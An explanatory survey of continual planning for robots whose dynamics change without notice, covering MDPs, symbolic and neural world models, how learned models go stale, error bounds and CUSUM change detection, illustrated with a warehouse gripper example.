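# Continual planning when a robot's environment changes without notice: detecting, repairing and safely using outdated models

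## Planning with a learned model in a world that changes

In continual planning under non-stationarity, a robot must choose actions for a series of tasks while the effects of those actions change. The robot plans with a transition model, which is learned from data and gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. Learning this model takes many trial actions, so it makes sense to reuse it across tasks. Reuse works as long as the floor, motors and gripper behave as they did when the robot gathered its data, but floors get wet and grippers wear out, usually without any signal to the robot.

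### States, actions and policies

Researchers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states (the possible conditions of the robot and its surroundings) and a set of actions. It also has a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R(s, a), a number that scores each step. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Keplinger and Mukhopadhyay, in *Decision-Making under Non-Stationarity*, illustrate the transition function with Frozen Lake, a toy grid on which a step goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slides to each side with probability 0.1. These probabilities stay fixed in a stationary environment but depend on time in a non-stationary one, where the transition function is written P_t.

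*Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning and Learning in Non-Stationary Settings* (Karia, Verma and colleagues, 2024) gives a more practical example, a warehouse robot with wheels, a camera and a gripper. In its simplest task, the robot starts at the first of two locations with an empty gripper, and the goal is to have the one box, which starts at the second location, at the first. Every step outside a goal state earns a reward of −1, so the best behaviour is to reach the goal as quickly as possible.

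A policy assigns an action to each state, and planning means computing a good policy from the transition model. The standard tool is the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best total reward obtainable from it:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over possible next states, and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. For the box task, the best plan is to drive to the box, pick it up, drive back and put it down. If the pick-up succeeds 90% of the time and nothing else fails, the robot needs an average of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, attempts, so the whole task takes about 4.11 steps on average.

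Now suppose the robot could instead fetch a human operator to lift the box, which takes four steps. If the grip succeeds 90% of the time, fetching the operator is much slower than gripping. Once the grip succeeds less than a quarter of the time, fetching the operator is quicker on average. The right action can therefore change while the box, the shelves and the goal stay the same, and a planner that still assumes a 90% success rate will keep gripping.

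A robot can also do without a model and learn the policy directly. Q-learning, a classic method of reinforcement learning (the study of learning from trial and reward), maintains an estimate Q(s, a) of the reward to come after each action in each state, and corrects it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ R(s, a) + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

where α sets the size of the correction. Workshop slides from the year before, by Karia, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic Exploration for Generalizable Planning & Learning in Non-Stationary Settings*, set out the trade. Q-learning needs little to begin with and can cope with change, since it never stops correcting. But it needs a lot of experience and transfers badly. The reason for the poor transfer is that each Q value blends what an action does with how much that helps towards one particular goal. Give the robot a new delivery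 address and most of the values are wrong, though the gripper works as before. With a transition model, a new address costs some computation and no trial actions at all.

The same slides also give reasons to doubt that a complete model is worth learning. It covers actions that the current task never needs, and a change in the environment can waste the effort spent learning them. Whether a model is worth learning therefore depends on how much of it is still accurate after each change.

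### Symbolic models and neural world models

A symbolic model describes each action by its preconditions, its effects and the probabilities of those effects. Karia and colleagues write theirs in PPDDL, a standard language for probabilistic planning problems. In words, the pick-up action looks like this:

| Part of the model | Pick-up (robot, location, box) |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The robot is at the location, the box is at the location, the gripper is empty |
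| Effect with probability 0.9 | The robot holds the box; the box is no longer at the location; the gripper is no longer empty |
| Effect with probability 0.1 | Nothing changes |

The entry applies to any robot, location and box, so the same description works for a warehouse with any number of boxes. It is also easy to correct, because the slip rate is a single number. However, in this formalism the state stays unchanged both when the gripper slips and when the action's precondition does not hold. Both cases produce the same record, so the robot cannot tell from one failed lift which occurred.

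A neural world model stores the same kind of knowledge in the weights of a network. *LeMémoire* (Pinon, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical current design. An encoder turns each camera image into a compact list of numbers, the latent state, so nobody has to choose in advance which facts to track, such as whether the gripper is empty. A predictor takes the last three latent states and actions and outputs the next latent state. To plan, the robot encodes a picture of the goal, searches for the action sequence whose predicted final state is closest to the encoded goal, carries out the first part of that sequence and then searches again.

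The drawback is that no weight or group of weights stores the 90% chance that a pick-up succeeds. As Pinon and colleagues point out, a deterministic predictor that minimises squared error learns the average of the outcomes that followed similar inputs. For the pick-up action, that average would lie nine tenths of the way towards "box in gripper" and one tenth towards "box on shelf", a situation that never occurs. Other designs avoid this. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3 and ran it on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. DreamerV3's latent state has a random component, which *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes as a set of discrete categorical variables, so in principle "held" and "slipped" can be separate outcomes with separate probabilities. DreamerV3 is also hard to classify as either planning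 or policy learning, because it trains a policy on trajectories that it generates inside the model.

Hidden physical properties are another problem for neural models. Pinon and colleagues give the examples of a more slippery floor and a motor that responds along a rotated axis. Neither change is visible in a single frame, so the model receives the same image and command as before, but the outcome is different.

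### A stream of tasks and no warning

Karia and colleagues formalize the problem as a stream of tasks M₁, …, Mₙ, each different from the one before it. The robot may take a fixed number of steps, its budget, on each task. The transition probabilities can change without notice at any time, even in the middle of a task. The aim is to complete as many tasks as possible within the total budget, which is n times the budget per task.

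Two tasks count as different if they differ in their objects, starting state, goal or transition probabilities. A spill halfway through a delivery therefore changes the task but not the goal, though to the robot it is still the same delivery. An attempt ends when the robot reaches the goal or runs out of time. A simulator then restores the starting state, and the robot can try again. "Tasks completed" counts successful attempts, so one delivery can add to the total many times.

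The experiments by Karia and colleagues test an easier problem than the one their paper defines. The dynamics changed only when a new task loaded, so every change coincided with something the robot could see. Each task also allowed 100,000 steps, which is a lot for a physical robot. At ten seconds per action, that many steps would take more than eleven days of continuous operation, with no simulator to reset the boxes.

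The lack of notice sets this problem apart from much of the earlier theory. Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *NS-Gym*, a simulation toolkit for changing MDPs, classify work by what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change, and whether it can find out the new values. In their example, a Frozen Lake becomes more slippery. The agent may learn that the ice has changed but not by how much, learn the exact new probability but lack the time to retrain, or learn nothing. Of the eleven formal treatments they compare, six assume that the agent gets notice and four assume that it does not. Three of those four are bandit problems, in which an agent picks repeatedly among options and only the rewards change. Unannounced change in the transitions has had less attention than the size of the literature suggests. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden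 Environmental Change* (2025) makes this harder assumption, that the agent becomes aware of a change only by experiencing it.

Control engineers were the first to study changing systems. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) covers seven decades of adaptive control, the real-time control of uncertain systems through adaptation and learning. Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues trace the idea of a "switching" environment, whose statistics jump from one regime to another, to work by Ackerson and Fu in 1970. In 1991 Campo and colleagues added a random waiting time before each switch. Meanwhile, planning and reinforcement learning developed as two approaches to solving MDPs. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) surveys their combination, of which Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna framework is an early example. Before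 2024, planning researchers had also built systems that revise symbolic action models. According to Karia and colleagues, those systems either handled only deterministic actions, and so could not represent a gripper that slips one time in ten, or waited passively for data, and so could not set out to investigate the slipping.

### What counts as a change in dynamics

Many things can change in a warehouse without making the robot's transition model wrong. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides a single step of interaction into five parts, any of which can shift: where the robot starts, how it observes, how its policy is carried out, how the state changes, and how the reward arises. Only a shift in how the state changes is a change in dynamics. The table applies this to the warehouse robot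 and adds goals, objects and bad luck.

| What changes | Warehouse example | Is the transition model now wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The box must go to a different shelf | No; the robot plans again |
| Reward | Late deliveries now cost more | No; the robot plans again |
| Objects | Ten more boxes of the usual kind arrive | No, if the model covers boxes in general |
| Observation | Dust on the camera hides a box | No, though its predictions appear to fail |
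| Nothing (ordinary noise) | The gripper slips on one lift in ten | No; the model predicts this |
| Dynamics | Oil on the gripper makes it slip on nine lifts in ten | Yes |

These distinctions are easiest to draw for a symbolic model. A neural world model takes in raw images, so dust on the lens can make its predictions wrong even when the gripper works normally. DreamerV3 also predicts rewards, so its reward predictions become wrong when the reward changes.

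Changes to objects and layout can be hard to classify as changes in state or in dynamics. *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments* (2026) groups them by timescale: people and vehicles that move while the robot watches, furniture that someone shifts between visits, and renovations over months or years. Tracking and mapping can treat many of these as updates to the current state. But Karia and colleagues count a corridor blocked by a spill as a change in dynamics, and whether it is one depends on the model's vocabulary. If the state includes a fact such as "corridor 3 is clear", the spill changes that fact and the rule for driving still holds. Without such a fact, the spill changes the dynamics, because the action "drive through corridor 3" no longer works.

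Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, found a similar dependence in learned models. They separate behavioural rules, such as what an action does, from the physical setting, such as layout and location. They trained two world-model methods in one room of a four-room grid and tested the models in the other rooms, where the same rules held. Prediction error rose in the new rooms when the input was the robot's global position, but stayed much more stable when the input was the distance to nearby obstacles. Mesbah and Wu call the distance input an optimistic reference because it suits this kind of move. Still, a model can start to fail in a world whose rules have not changed because it represents location poorly for the new setting. Wibowo and colleagues make the general point that model error alone does not show that the environment changed. The model may have been wrong about part of the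 warehouse from the start, rather than having gone out of date.

Noise needs separate treatment because a few noisy results can look like change. Keplinger and Mukhopadhyay distinguish uncertainty within the decision process, such as the known chance of slipping, from external uncertainty, which arises when the environment changes. If a robot's grip succeeds 90% of the time, the probability of three failures in a row is one in a thousand, so a robot that lifts boxes all day will occasionally see such runs even when nothing has changed. In *NovGrid*, Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022) define an outlier as an unusual result from an unchanged distribution and a novelty as a sudden change in the environment that replaces the distribution, but a robot cannot tell from a single lift which of the two has occurred.

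It is also not always possible to tell which part has changed. If the robot turns left on the command to turn right, the cause may be in the software that issues commands or in the motor that carries them out. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying an unknown source of change from interaction data to future research. For many purposes the robot does not need to know the source, because its predictions about "turn right" need the same correction either way.

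### Abrupt, gradual and recurring change

When oil drips onto the gripper, the success rate falls from 90% to 10% between one lift and the next. This abrupt change has a clear change point, which is the moment the true probabilities change. The robot then needs to quickly notice the change and stop relying on data from before the spill.

Wear is gradual, with no single moment of change. If a gripper pad's success rate declines from 90% to 70% over 10,000 lifts, each lift lowers it by 0.002 percentage points, too little to distinguish from ordinary slips. The robot has to keep updating its estimate, which will always lag a little. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) notes that wear is local in industrial machines with many independent carts, because some carts run much more than others. It also objects to the assumption, common in research, that a learner can train on many environments with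 the same kind of change, since a factory line ages only once. Pinon and colleagues, by contrast, train on data from many simulated worlds with different friction, damping and motor response.

Some changes recur. A robot that carries heavy crates in the morning and empty ones in the afternoon accelerates and brakes differently in each half of the day, so a model learned one morning is accurate again the next morning. Conditions can also drift gradually back to earlier values. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) models this kind of drift as a hidden quantity that follows something like a noisy sine wave.

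A design that suits one of the three patterns may fail on another. Run and Ding (2026) observe in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* that an agent that uses only recent data can excel under one-way drift, and that one that retains everything can excel when old conditions return. In the warehouse, the first agent would relearn the heavy crates every morning, and the second would keep averaging in data from before the oil spill. Run and Ding therefore recommend testing any memory mechanism on one case where it should discard old data and another where it should recover them. Good results on sudden changes alone are weak evidence that a mechanism can also handle wear.

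### Measuring success

The most direct measure is the number of tasks completed within the budget, as in the problem statement. Plotting this number against the steps used shows how much experience a method needs before it becomes productive. The total alone can mislead for the same reason that average reward can. Run and Ding describe two agents with similar average rewards. One recovers immediately after each change, while the other fails badly and makes up the difference later, before the next change.

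Adaptive delay measures how many steps a method takes to recover. Karia and colleagues compare each method with an Oracle, a planner that has the true transition probabilities, and count the steps until the method's performance stays within two standard deviations of the Oracle's in every episode. Their earlier slides set the threshold at 10% of the Oracle's performance instead, so delays under the two definitions are not directly comparable. They credit the measure to Balloch and colleagues, whose version, "adaptive efficiency", instead counts the steps until the agent's own performance settles, at whatever level.

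In an experiment by Balloch and colleagues, an agent converged by their measure but might never converge by the Oracle's standard. They trained it with proximal policy optimization, a widely used method that learns a policy without a model, on a small grid where one of two keys opens a door. After 500,000 steps they switched which key opened the door. Performance collapsed, then settled after roughly 300,000 more steps at a reward of about 0.8, lower than before the switch. Because the two standards can differ in this way, they report the final level of performance as a separate figure.

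Dynamic regret adds up what the robot lost along the way. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) defines it over N episodes as

R_N = Σ [ J(π*ₙ, fₙ) − J(πₙ, fₙ) ]

where fₙ is the true dynamics in episode n, πₙ the robot's policy, π*ₙ the best policy for those dynamics, and J the expected total reward. The older notion, static regret, compares the robot with the best single policy for the whole period, and in a changing world that is too low a bar.

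The gripper example shows how static and dynamic regret differ. The robot makes 200 lifts, the oil spill happens after the hundredth, and fetching a human takes four steps, as before. A fully informed planner grips for the first 100 lifts, which takes about 111 expected steps, then fetches the human for the rest, which takes 400, for a total of about 511. The best fixed policy is to fetch the human every time, which takes 800 steps. A robot that follows it has a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of about 289. If a robot instead grips from the start and needs 20 lifts after the spill to notice the change, each of those lifts takes ten steps on average instead of four, so its dynamic regret is 20 × 6 = 120. In this simple case, dynamic regret is the delay in noticing the change multiplied by the extra steps each outdated decision takes.

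The lowest achievable dynamic regret depends on how much the environment changes. Theorists measure this change with a variation budget, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, defines as the sum of the distances between successive MDPs. The budget is useful for proving bounds, but it doesn't distinguish sudden from gradual change. A spill that cuts the success rate from 90% to 10% instantly and wear that does the same over a year count equally toward the budget, though the robot would notice the spill within a shift and might miss the wear for months.

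None of these measures include damage. In the formulation of Karia and colleagues, a step in which the robot drops a crate scores −1, the same as a step that only wastes time, and a mistake can at worst use up the rest of an attempt.

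## What makes a learned model out of date

### Staleness and the shifted region

A transition model makes a separate prediction for every state and action, so it can go out of date for one action while it stays accurate for the rest. A common measure of how far a prediction is off is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, define it in a form equivalent to

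TV(p, q) = max over events A of | p(A) − q(A) |

When the gripper's success rate falls from 90% to 50%, the old and new distributions differ most on the event "the robot now holds the box". The probability of that event drops by 0.4, so the distance between the distributions is 0.4. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outcome in common.

A model is stale at a state-action pair if its prediction there was accurate before the environment changed and is inaccurate afterward. Accurate here means within some tolerance, because a model learned from a limited number of trials is almost never exactly right. Karia and colleagues, for example, estimate effect probabilities from 100 runs of a test policy. If a robot's attempts to lift an object succeed 90% of the time, an estimate of that rate from 100 attempts has a standard error of three percentage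 points, so an estimate of 87% is about as good as the robot can expect.

Qu and colleagues define the shifted region as the set of state-action pairs whose transition probabilities differ between two environments, here the warehouse before and after a change. This region is a property of the world, so the model need not be stale everywhere in it. If the robot has never learned to lift crates from the top shelf, oil on the gripper puts those lifts in the shifted region, but the model's predictions for them are not stale because they were never accurate.

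Qu and colleagues expect the shifted region to be small in many applications, such as a cooking agent in a kitchen with a new layout. In a small warehouse, this holds for some changes but not others. With 20 locations and one box, there are 420 states, 400 with the box at a location and 20 with it in the gripper. In each state the robot can drive to any of the 19 other locations, try to pick up or try to put down, which makes 8,820 state-action pairs. Oil on the gripper changes only 20 of them, the pick-ups where the robot and box are in the same place. Worn wheels change all 7,980 driving pairs, about 90% of the total. Many changes to a robot's own body are similarly widespread. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a new payload, which can affect almost every movement.

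A symbolic model may need only a small repair even when the shifted region is large. For example, correcting one slip rate fixes all 20 pick-up pairs.

Qu and colleagues also study "β-separable" shifts, meaning each pair's distribution either stays the same or moves by at least β. This minimum makes it possible to recognise a shifted pair from a finite number of trials. Oil that cuts the success rate from 90% to 10% satisfies the condition with β = 0.8. Gradual wear does not, because after a single lift every pick-up is in the shifted region but no prediction is noticeably wrong.

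### New outcomes and new probabilities

A model can be wrong about which outcomes an action can have, or about how often they occur. Suppose the gripper starts dropping boxes on the floor. The model's pick-up entry lists only two effects, "held" and "nothing changes", so it gives a box on the floor probability zero, and one such observation shows that the entry is wrong. Karia and colleagues call this observation inconsistent with the model. When an action's precondition holds, an observation is consistent if it matches any listed effect with a probability above zero.

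Now suppose the gripper slips on eight lifts in ten instead of one in ten. The model allows for both slips and successes, so only the slip rate is wrong, and estimating it takes many lifts. Total variation distance does not reflect how many lifts are needed to detect a change. The higher slip rate moves the distribution by 0.7. If one box in a hundred lands on the floor, which the model treats as impossible, the distribution moves by only 0.01, but the first such box is enough to show that the model is wrong.

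Karia and colleagues tested the consequences with two levers, either of which could take the agent to its goal. The levers succeeded with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 in the first task and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second, and each task lasted 1,000 steps. A learner that reacted only to inconsistent outcomes kept pulling the first lever and reached the goal about 950 times in total. Their own method, which adds a statistical test of the proportions, switched levers and reached the goal about 1,550 times. Never switching would average 900 successes and switching instantly would average 1,700, so the test secured most of the possible gain.

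Their convergence theorem does not cover this kind of change. It uses a "variational distance", which counts the transitions that are consistent with one model but not another. This is different from total variation distance. For example, two grippers with success rates of 90% and 20% have a total variation distance of 0.7 but a variational distance of zero. The theorem therefore concerns learning which outcomes are possible and does not guarantee that their probabilities are learned.

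A change to an action's rules can also look like a change in the probabilities of its outcomes. If the gripper can no longer hold heavy boxes, the pick-up action has gained a precondition that the box be light, but each failed lift still looks like an ordinary slip.

### Three explanations for a failed prediction

A learned model may predict badly because it is out of date, because it was inaccurate from the start, or because the robot has reached states for which it has no data. A single bad prediction looks the same in all three cases, so the robot can tell them apart only by using its earlier records.

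| Explanation | Warehouse example | Earlier records | What to do with the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | 180 of the first 200 lifts succeeded, then 4 of the next 20 | Good predictions, then bad ones, for the same action | Stop relying on it for this action |
| Never accurate | The first five lifts all succeeded, so the model predicts no slips; the true rate was always 90% | Few trials, with errors soon after | Keep it and collect more |
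| No data | The robot has lifted only cardboard boxes and now meets glass ones | No trials of this kind | Keep it; it concerns other boxes |

The "never accurate" example is quite likely, because a gripper with a 90% success rate has a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row. The right response also differs between the rows. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that training on outdated transitions can slow adaptation, while removing them may discard data that is still useful.

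Some systems don't try to separate the three. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) trains DreamerV3 until it converges and then compares the model's predictions with what happens. It counts any error more than three standard deviations from its running mean as a change, on the assumption that previously unseen robot states will produce measurable errors. An unfamiliar aisle could therefore trigger the same alarm as a damaged motor. This is defensible if the response is more training, which both cases call for, but the alarm is a poor basis for deciding what to delete.

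A stream of tasks makes the "no data" case common. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound on a policy's value error with two parts, the model's own error and the difference between the policy and the one that collected the data. A new delivery address changes the policy, so the second part can grow even if the warehouse stays the same. Mesbah and Wu's models lost accuracy in new rooms even though the rules of motion were unchanged. Simple readouts trained on a network's latent states in one room also did not always work in another.

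A symbolic model can hide gaps in the robot's data because its pick-up entry covers every box, including kinds the robot has never touched. The robot can recognise the glass boxes as new only if it has records more detailed than the model.

### Change as a hidden variable

A correct model never goes out of date if it represents whatever can change as a variable. For example, the transition function can be written as P(s′ | s, a, θ), where θ is the condition of the gripper, dry or oily. Oil dripping onto the gripper changes only θ, and the function stays fixed. If the robot still plans for a dry gripper, its error is a wrong belief about θ rather than an outdated model.

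*An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Yeung and Zhang, 1999) introduced a version called the hidden-mode MDP. It has a small number of modes, each a separate MDP, and the world switches between them at random with fixed probabilities. In *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013), θ takes a new value at the start of each task and keeps it throughout. This makes θ easier to infer, but the model can't represent a change during a task, such as a spill halfway through a delivery. *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* (2025) applies a generalized form of this model to robots, with hidden factors that can affect both dynamics and rewards.

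The redescription also shows that whether a world counts as "changing" depends partly on how it is described. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) considers a choice between two options. The first pays 1 with probability 0.8. For the second, a coin flip before every step sets the probability of payment to either 0 or 1. This could be described as a world that keeps changing or as a fixed world in which the second option pays half the time, and no data could decide between the two. The paper therefore defines non-stationarity by what the agent can experience, not by hidden probabilities. In the warehouse, it matters how long a condition lasts. Oil that comes and goes at random between lifts amounts to a lower success rate, whereas the robot can learn about oil that stays for a week and use what it learns.

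The same example shows a weakness of dynamic regret. A planner that knew every coin flip would earn 0.9 per step on average, while an agent that cannot see the flips can average at most 0.8. Even the best such agent therefore accumulates an average of 0.1 in dynamic regret per step, so high dynamic regret does not necessarily mean that an agent adapted badly.

A robot whose model includes a hidden variable still has to learn how the environment behaves in each condition and work out which condition it is in. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021) proves that the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the number of hidden contexts, though learning becomes efficient if the agent finds out afterwards which context it was in. Planning is hard even with a complete model. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) reports that hidden-mode MDPs are PSPACE-complete, so no efficient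 general solution is known. The list of modes can also be incomplete, as when a model has modes for "dry" and "oily" but none for a bent finger.

Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, argue that an agent cannot in general identify the current mode. For any method of guessing among m modes, they construct a world in which the guess is right with probability 1/m, no better than chance. But all the modes in that world have the same transition probabilities, so actions have the same effects in every mode. The proof does not establish how well an agent can identify modes that change the effects of its actions.

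They also prove that Q-learning, with a suitable fixed exploration policy, converges to the best policy for the average of the modes. For some robots, that policy works poorly. Suppose a gripper succeeds 90% of the time in half of all weeks and 20% in the rest, because of oil. A robot that plans for the 55% average will keep retrying through a whole oily week, even though fetching a person would be quicker.

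### How prediction errors add up

A small error at each step can become a large error in the value of a plan. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that the model's prediction is off by a total variation distance of at most e at every state and action. Let V be the true value of some policy and V̂ its value according to the model. The immediate rewards are the same, so the difference comes from the next state:

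V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′) − P̂(s′)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the cost of misplacing probability now. No value exceeds 1/(1 − γ), the total from earning 1 at every step, so misplacing e of the probability changes the sum by at most e/(1 − γ). The second sum is an average of the errors at the next states, so it is at most D, the largest value error in any state. Together these give D ≤ γe/(1 − γ) + γD, and therefore

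D ≤ γe / (1 − γ)²

This is the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that it overstates the error, because the derivation lets the model misplace a further e at every step until it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much the true and predicted distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − e)ᵗ after t steps. This leads to the smallest bound that holds in every case:

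D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − e))

With an error of one percentage point per step, e = 0.01, the two bounds are as follows.

| Discount γ | Largest possible value | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

At a discount factor of γ = 0.9, which Karia and colleagues use, rewards more than a few dozen steps away hardly count, and the error is at most 9% of the largest possible value. At γ = 0.99, the simulation lemma allows an error of 99 when the largest possible value is 100, so it is almost uninformative. The improved bound still allows an error of half the largest possible value.

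These bounds compare the same policy under two sets of dynamics. In *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments*, Csáji and Monostori (2008) instead compare the best values achievable under each. They prove that if rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the transition probabilities change by at most e in total variation distance, the optimal value changes by at most 2γe/(1 − γ)². The extra factor of 2 appears because their formula allows values of either sign. An earlier bound also grew with the number of states. In the 420-state warehouse, if a change redirects one state-action pair from one certain outcome to another, their bound is smaller than the earlier one by a factor of 210.

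Changes in rewards do less damage than changes in transitions, because their effect grows with 1/(1 − γ) rather than its square. Csáji and Monostori saw the same pattern in experiments with 1,000 random grid worlds per setting. A standard learning method tolerated even large changes in costs, but large changes in transitions sharply reduced its performance.

A robot that follows the best plan according to its model can lose up to twice the value error, because the model may overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one. At γ = 0.99, even Lobel and Parr's bound allows this loss to reach 99.5 out of 100. Their worst case is unusual, though. It has two states, one with a reward of 1 per step and one with no reward. Under one set of dynamics the agent stays in the rewarding state forever, and under the other it has a small chance at each step of moving permanently to the state with no reward.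 After most failed lifts, by contrast, the robot can try again.

### Errors that change the decision

We can calculate the actual loss for the gripper. If an attempt takes one step and fetching a person takes four, retrying is better as long as the success rate is above 25%. The table shows what happens when the model's estimate is still 90%, so the robot always retries.

| True success rate | Total variation distance from the model | Average steps if retrying | Best choice | Steps lost per lift |
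|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 1.11 | Retry | 0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 2 | Retry | 0 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 3.33 | Retry | 0 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 5 | Fetch a person | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 10 | Fetch a person | 6 |

If the success rate of a lift falls from 90% to 50%, the model becomes badly inaccurate, and the robot's deliveries will take longer than it predicts. But an up-to-date model would produce the same plan, so updating the model wouldn't make deliveries faster. A fall to 20% does change the best plan, and the robot then takes an average of one extra step per lift until it notices. A nearly correct model can also produce the wrong plan. If it puts the rate at 26% when the true rate is 24%, the robot will keep retrying when it should stop, though this adds an average of only 0.17 steps per lift.

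Total variation distance is therefore a poor guide to how urgently a model needs repair. The urgency depends on whether the error changes which plan is best and, if so, how far the true model lies past the threshold where the best plan changes. Csáji and Monostori cite a related general theorem that a plan based on estimated values is exactly optimal if those values are close enough to the optimal ones.

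A pessimistic error can last longer. If someone cleans the gripper while the success rate in the model is still 20%, the robot keeps fetching people and never discovers that retrying has become quicker.

### When the next task needs what this one ignores

Suppose the success rate has fallen to 50% and the robot has not updated its model, since retrying is still best. The next task involves boxes on a high shelf, where the robot must raise its platform and line up again for every attempt. An attempt now takes three steps and fetching a person still takes four, so retrying is worthwhile only if the success rate is above 75%. Because its model still has the rate at 90%, the robot retries, which takes six steps on average instead of four. The gripper is the same in both tasks, but the model's error, which was harmless in the first, now adds an average of two steps per lift.

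*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) provides a way to analyse how such demands accumulate. Two models are value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for a given set of policies and value functions. This is stricter than requiring a model to lead to the right plan, since success rates of 90% and 50% generally give different updates even when retrying is the best choice under both. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of adequate models shrinks as more policies and value functions are included, until only the true model remains.

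It shrinks faster when the tasks are more varied. In the 420-state warehouse, each state-action pair has 419 probabilities that can vary independently. Under their formula, a dozen different value functions, roughly what a dozen delivery goals might supply, can leave about 400 of these free for each pair, even if the planner considers every action. A robot that makes only a few similar deliveries can therefore use a very inaccurate model, while one that may receive any task needs a nearly accurate one.

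Repairing every error at once is also a poor approach. In one experiment by Karia and colleagues, a simulated elevator system, a change made some actions newly possible in states that took a very long time to reach, but the current task did not need those actions. A learner that relearned its whole model after each inconsistency used all 100,000 of its allowed steps on them and never solved the task. Even Q-learning did better. In a block-stacking experiment, by contrast, their own method needed no further learning between the second task and the third and matched the fully informed Oracle, although at least one action had changed. The next change required some relearning.

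These results support recording an error when it appears and postponing the repair until a plan depends on it. Karia and colleagues' method relearns only the parts of the model that observations have contradicted, but it does not yet consider the goal, so it can still run trials to learn details that the current task never uses.

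## Detecting change from failed predictions

Every detector trades detection delay, the number of steps between a change and the alarm, against false alarms, which are alarms when nothing has changed. A robot that raises an alarm at every gripper slip will spend much of its time relearning a gripper that works normally. Waiting for a hundred slips would make false alarms very rare, but if the gripper has changed, the robot would plan with an outdated model in the meantime.

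### The CUSUM test

The standard way to manage this trade is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a learning agent. Suppose for now that the robot knows the gripper's normal success rate, 90%, and the rate it would have after an oil spill, 20%. It does not know whether the spill has happened. After each attempt it computes the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the outcome is under the two rates:

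L = log [ p_new(outcome) / p_old(outcome) ]

A slip has probability 0.8 after the spill and 0.1 before it, so it scores log 8, or about 2.08. A success scores log(0.2/0.9), or about −1.50. Because these are logarithms, the robot can combine the evidence from many attempts by adding the scores. CUSUM keeps a running sum that never falls below zero:

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Lₜ), with W₀ = 0

The reset at zero keeps old successes from delaying the alarm. Without it, a thousand normal attempts would bring the sum to about −1,150, and after the spill it would take about 840 attempts just to return to zero.

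The robot raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold h. The false alarm rate is one divided by the average number of attempts before a false alarm. Lorden proved that the threshold h = |log α| keeps this rate at or below α. For α = 0.001, the threshold is 6.91, and false alarms come at least 1,000 attempts apart on average. Starting from zero, W reaches 6.2 after three slips in a row and 8.3 after four, so the fourth slip triggers the alarm.

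After a change, the sum rises at each attempt by the average value of L under the new rate. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data from one distribution can be told apart from data from another:

D(p_new ‖ p_old) = Σ p_new(outcome) log [ p_new(outcome) / p_old(outcome) ]

The expected delay is therefore roughly the threshold divided by the rate of climb, or |log α| / D. The approximation becomes exact as α approaches zero, and in that limit no detector with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay.

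| Success rate falls from 90% to | Divergence D | Attempts to detect, α = 0.001 | Attempts to detect, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.363 | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.511 | 14 | 27 |
| 80% | 0.044 | 156 | 311 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the delay, so a stricter threshold adds little delay when the change is large. Small changes take a long time to detect at any threshold. The fall to 80% is a seventh the size of the fall to 20%, but it takes about 30 times as long to detect. A fall to 85% would take about 565 attempts.

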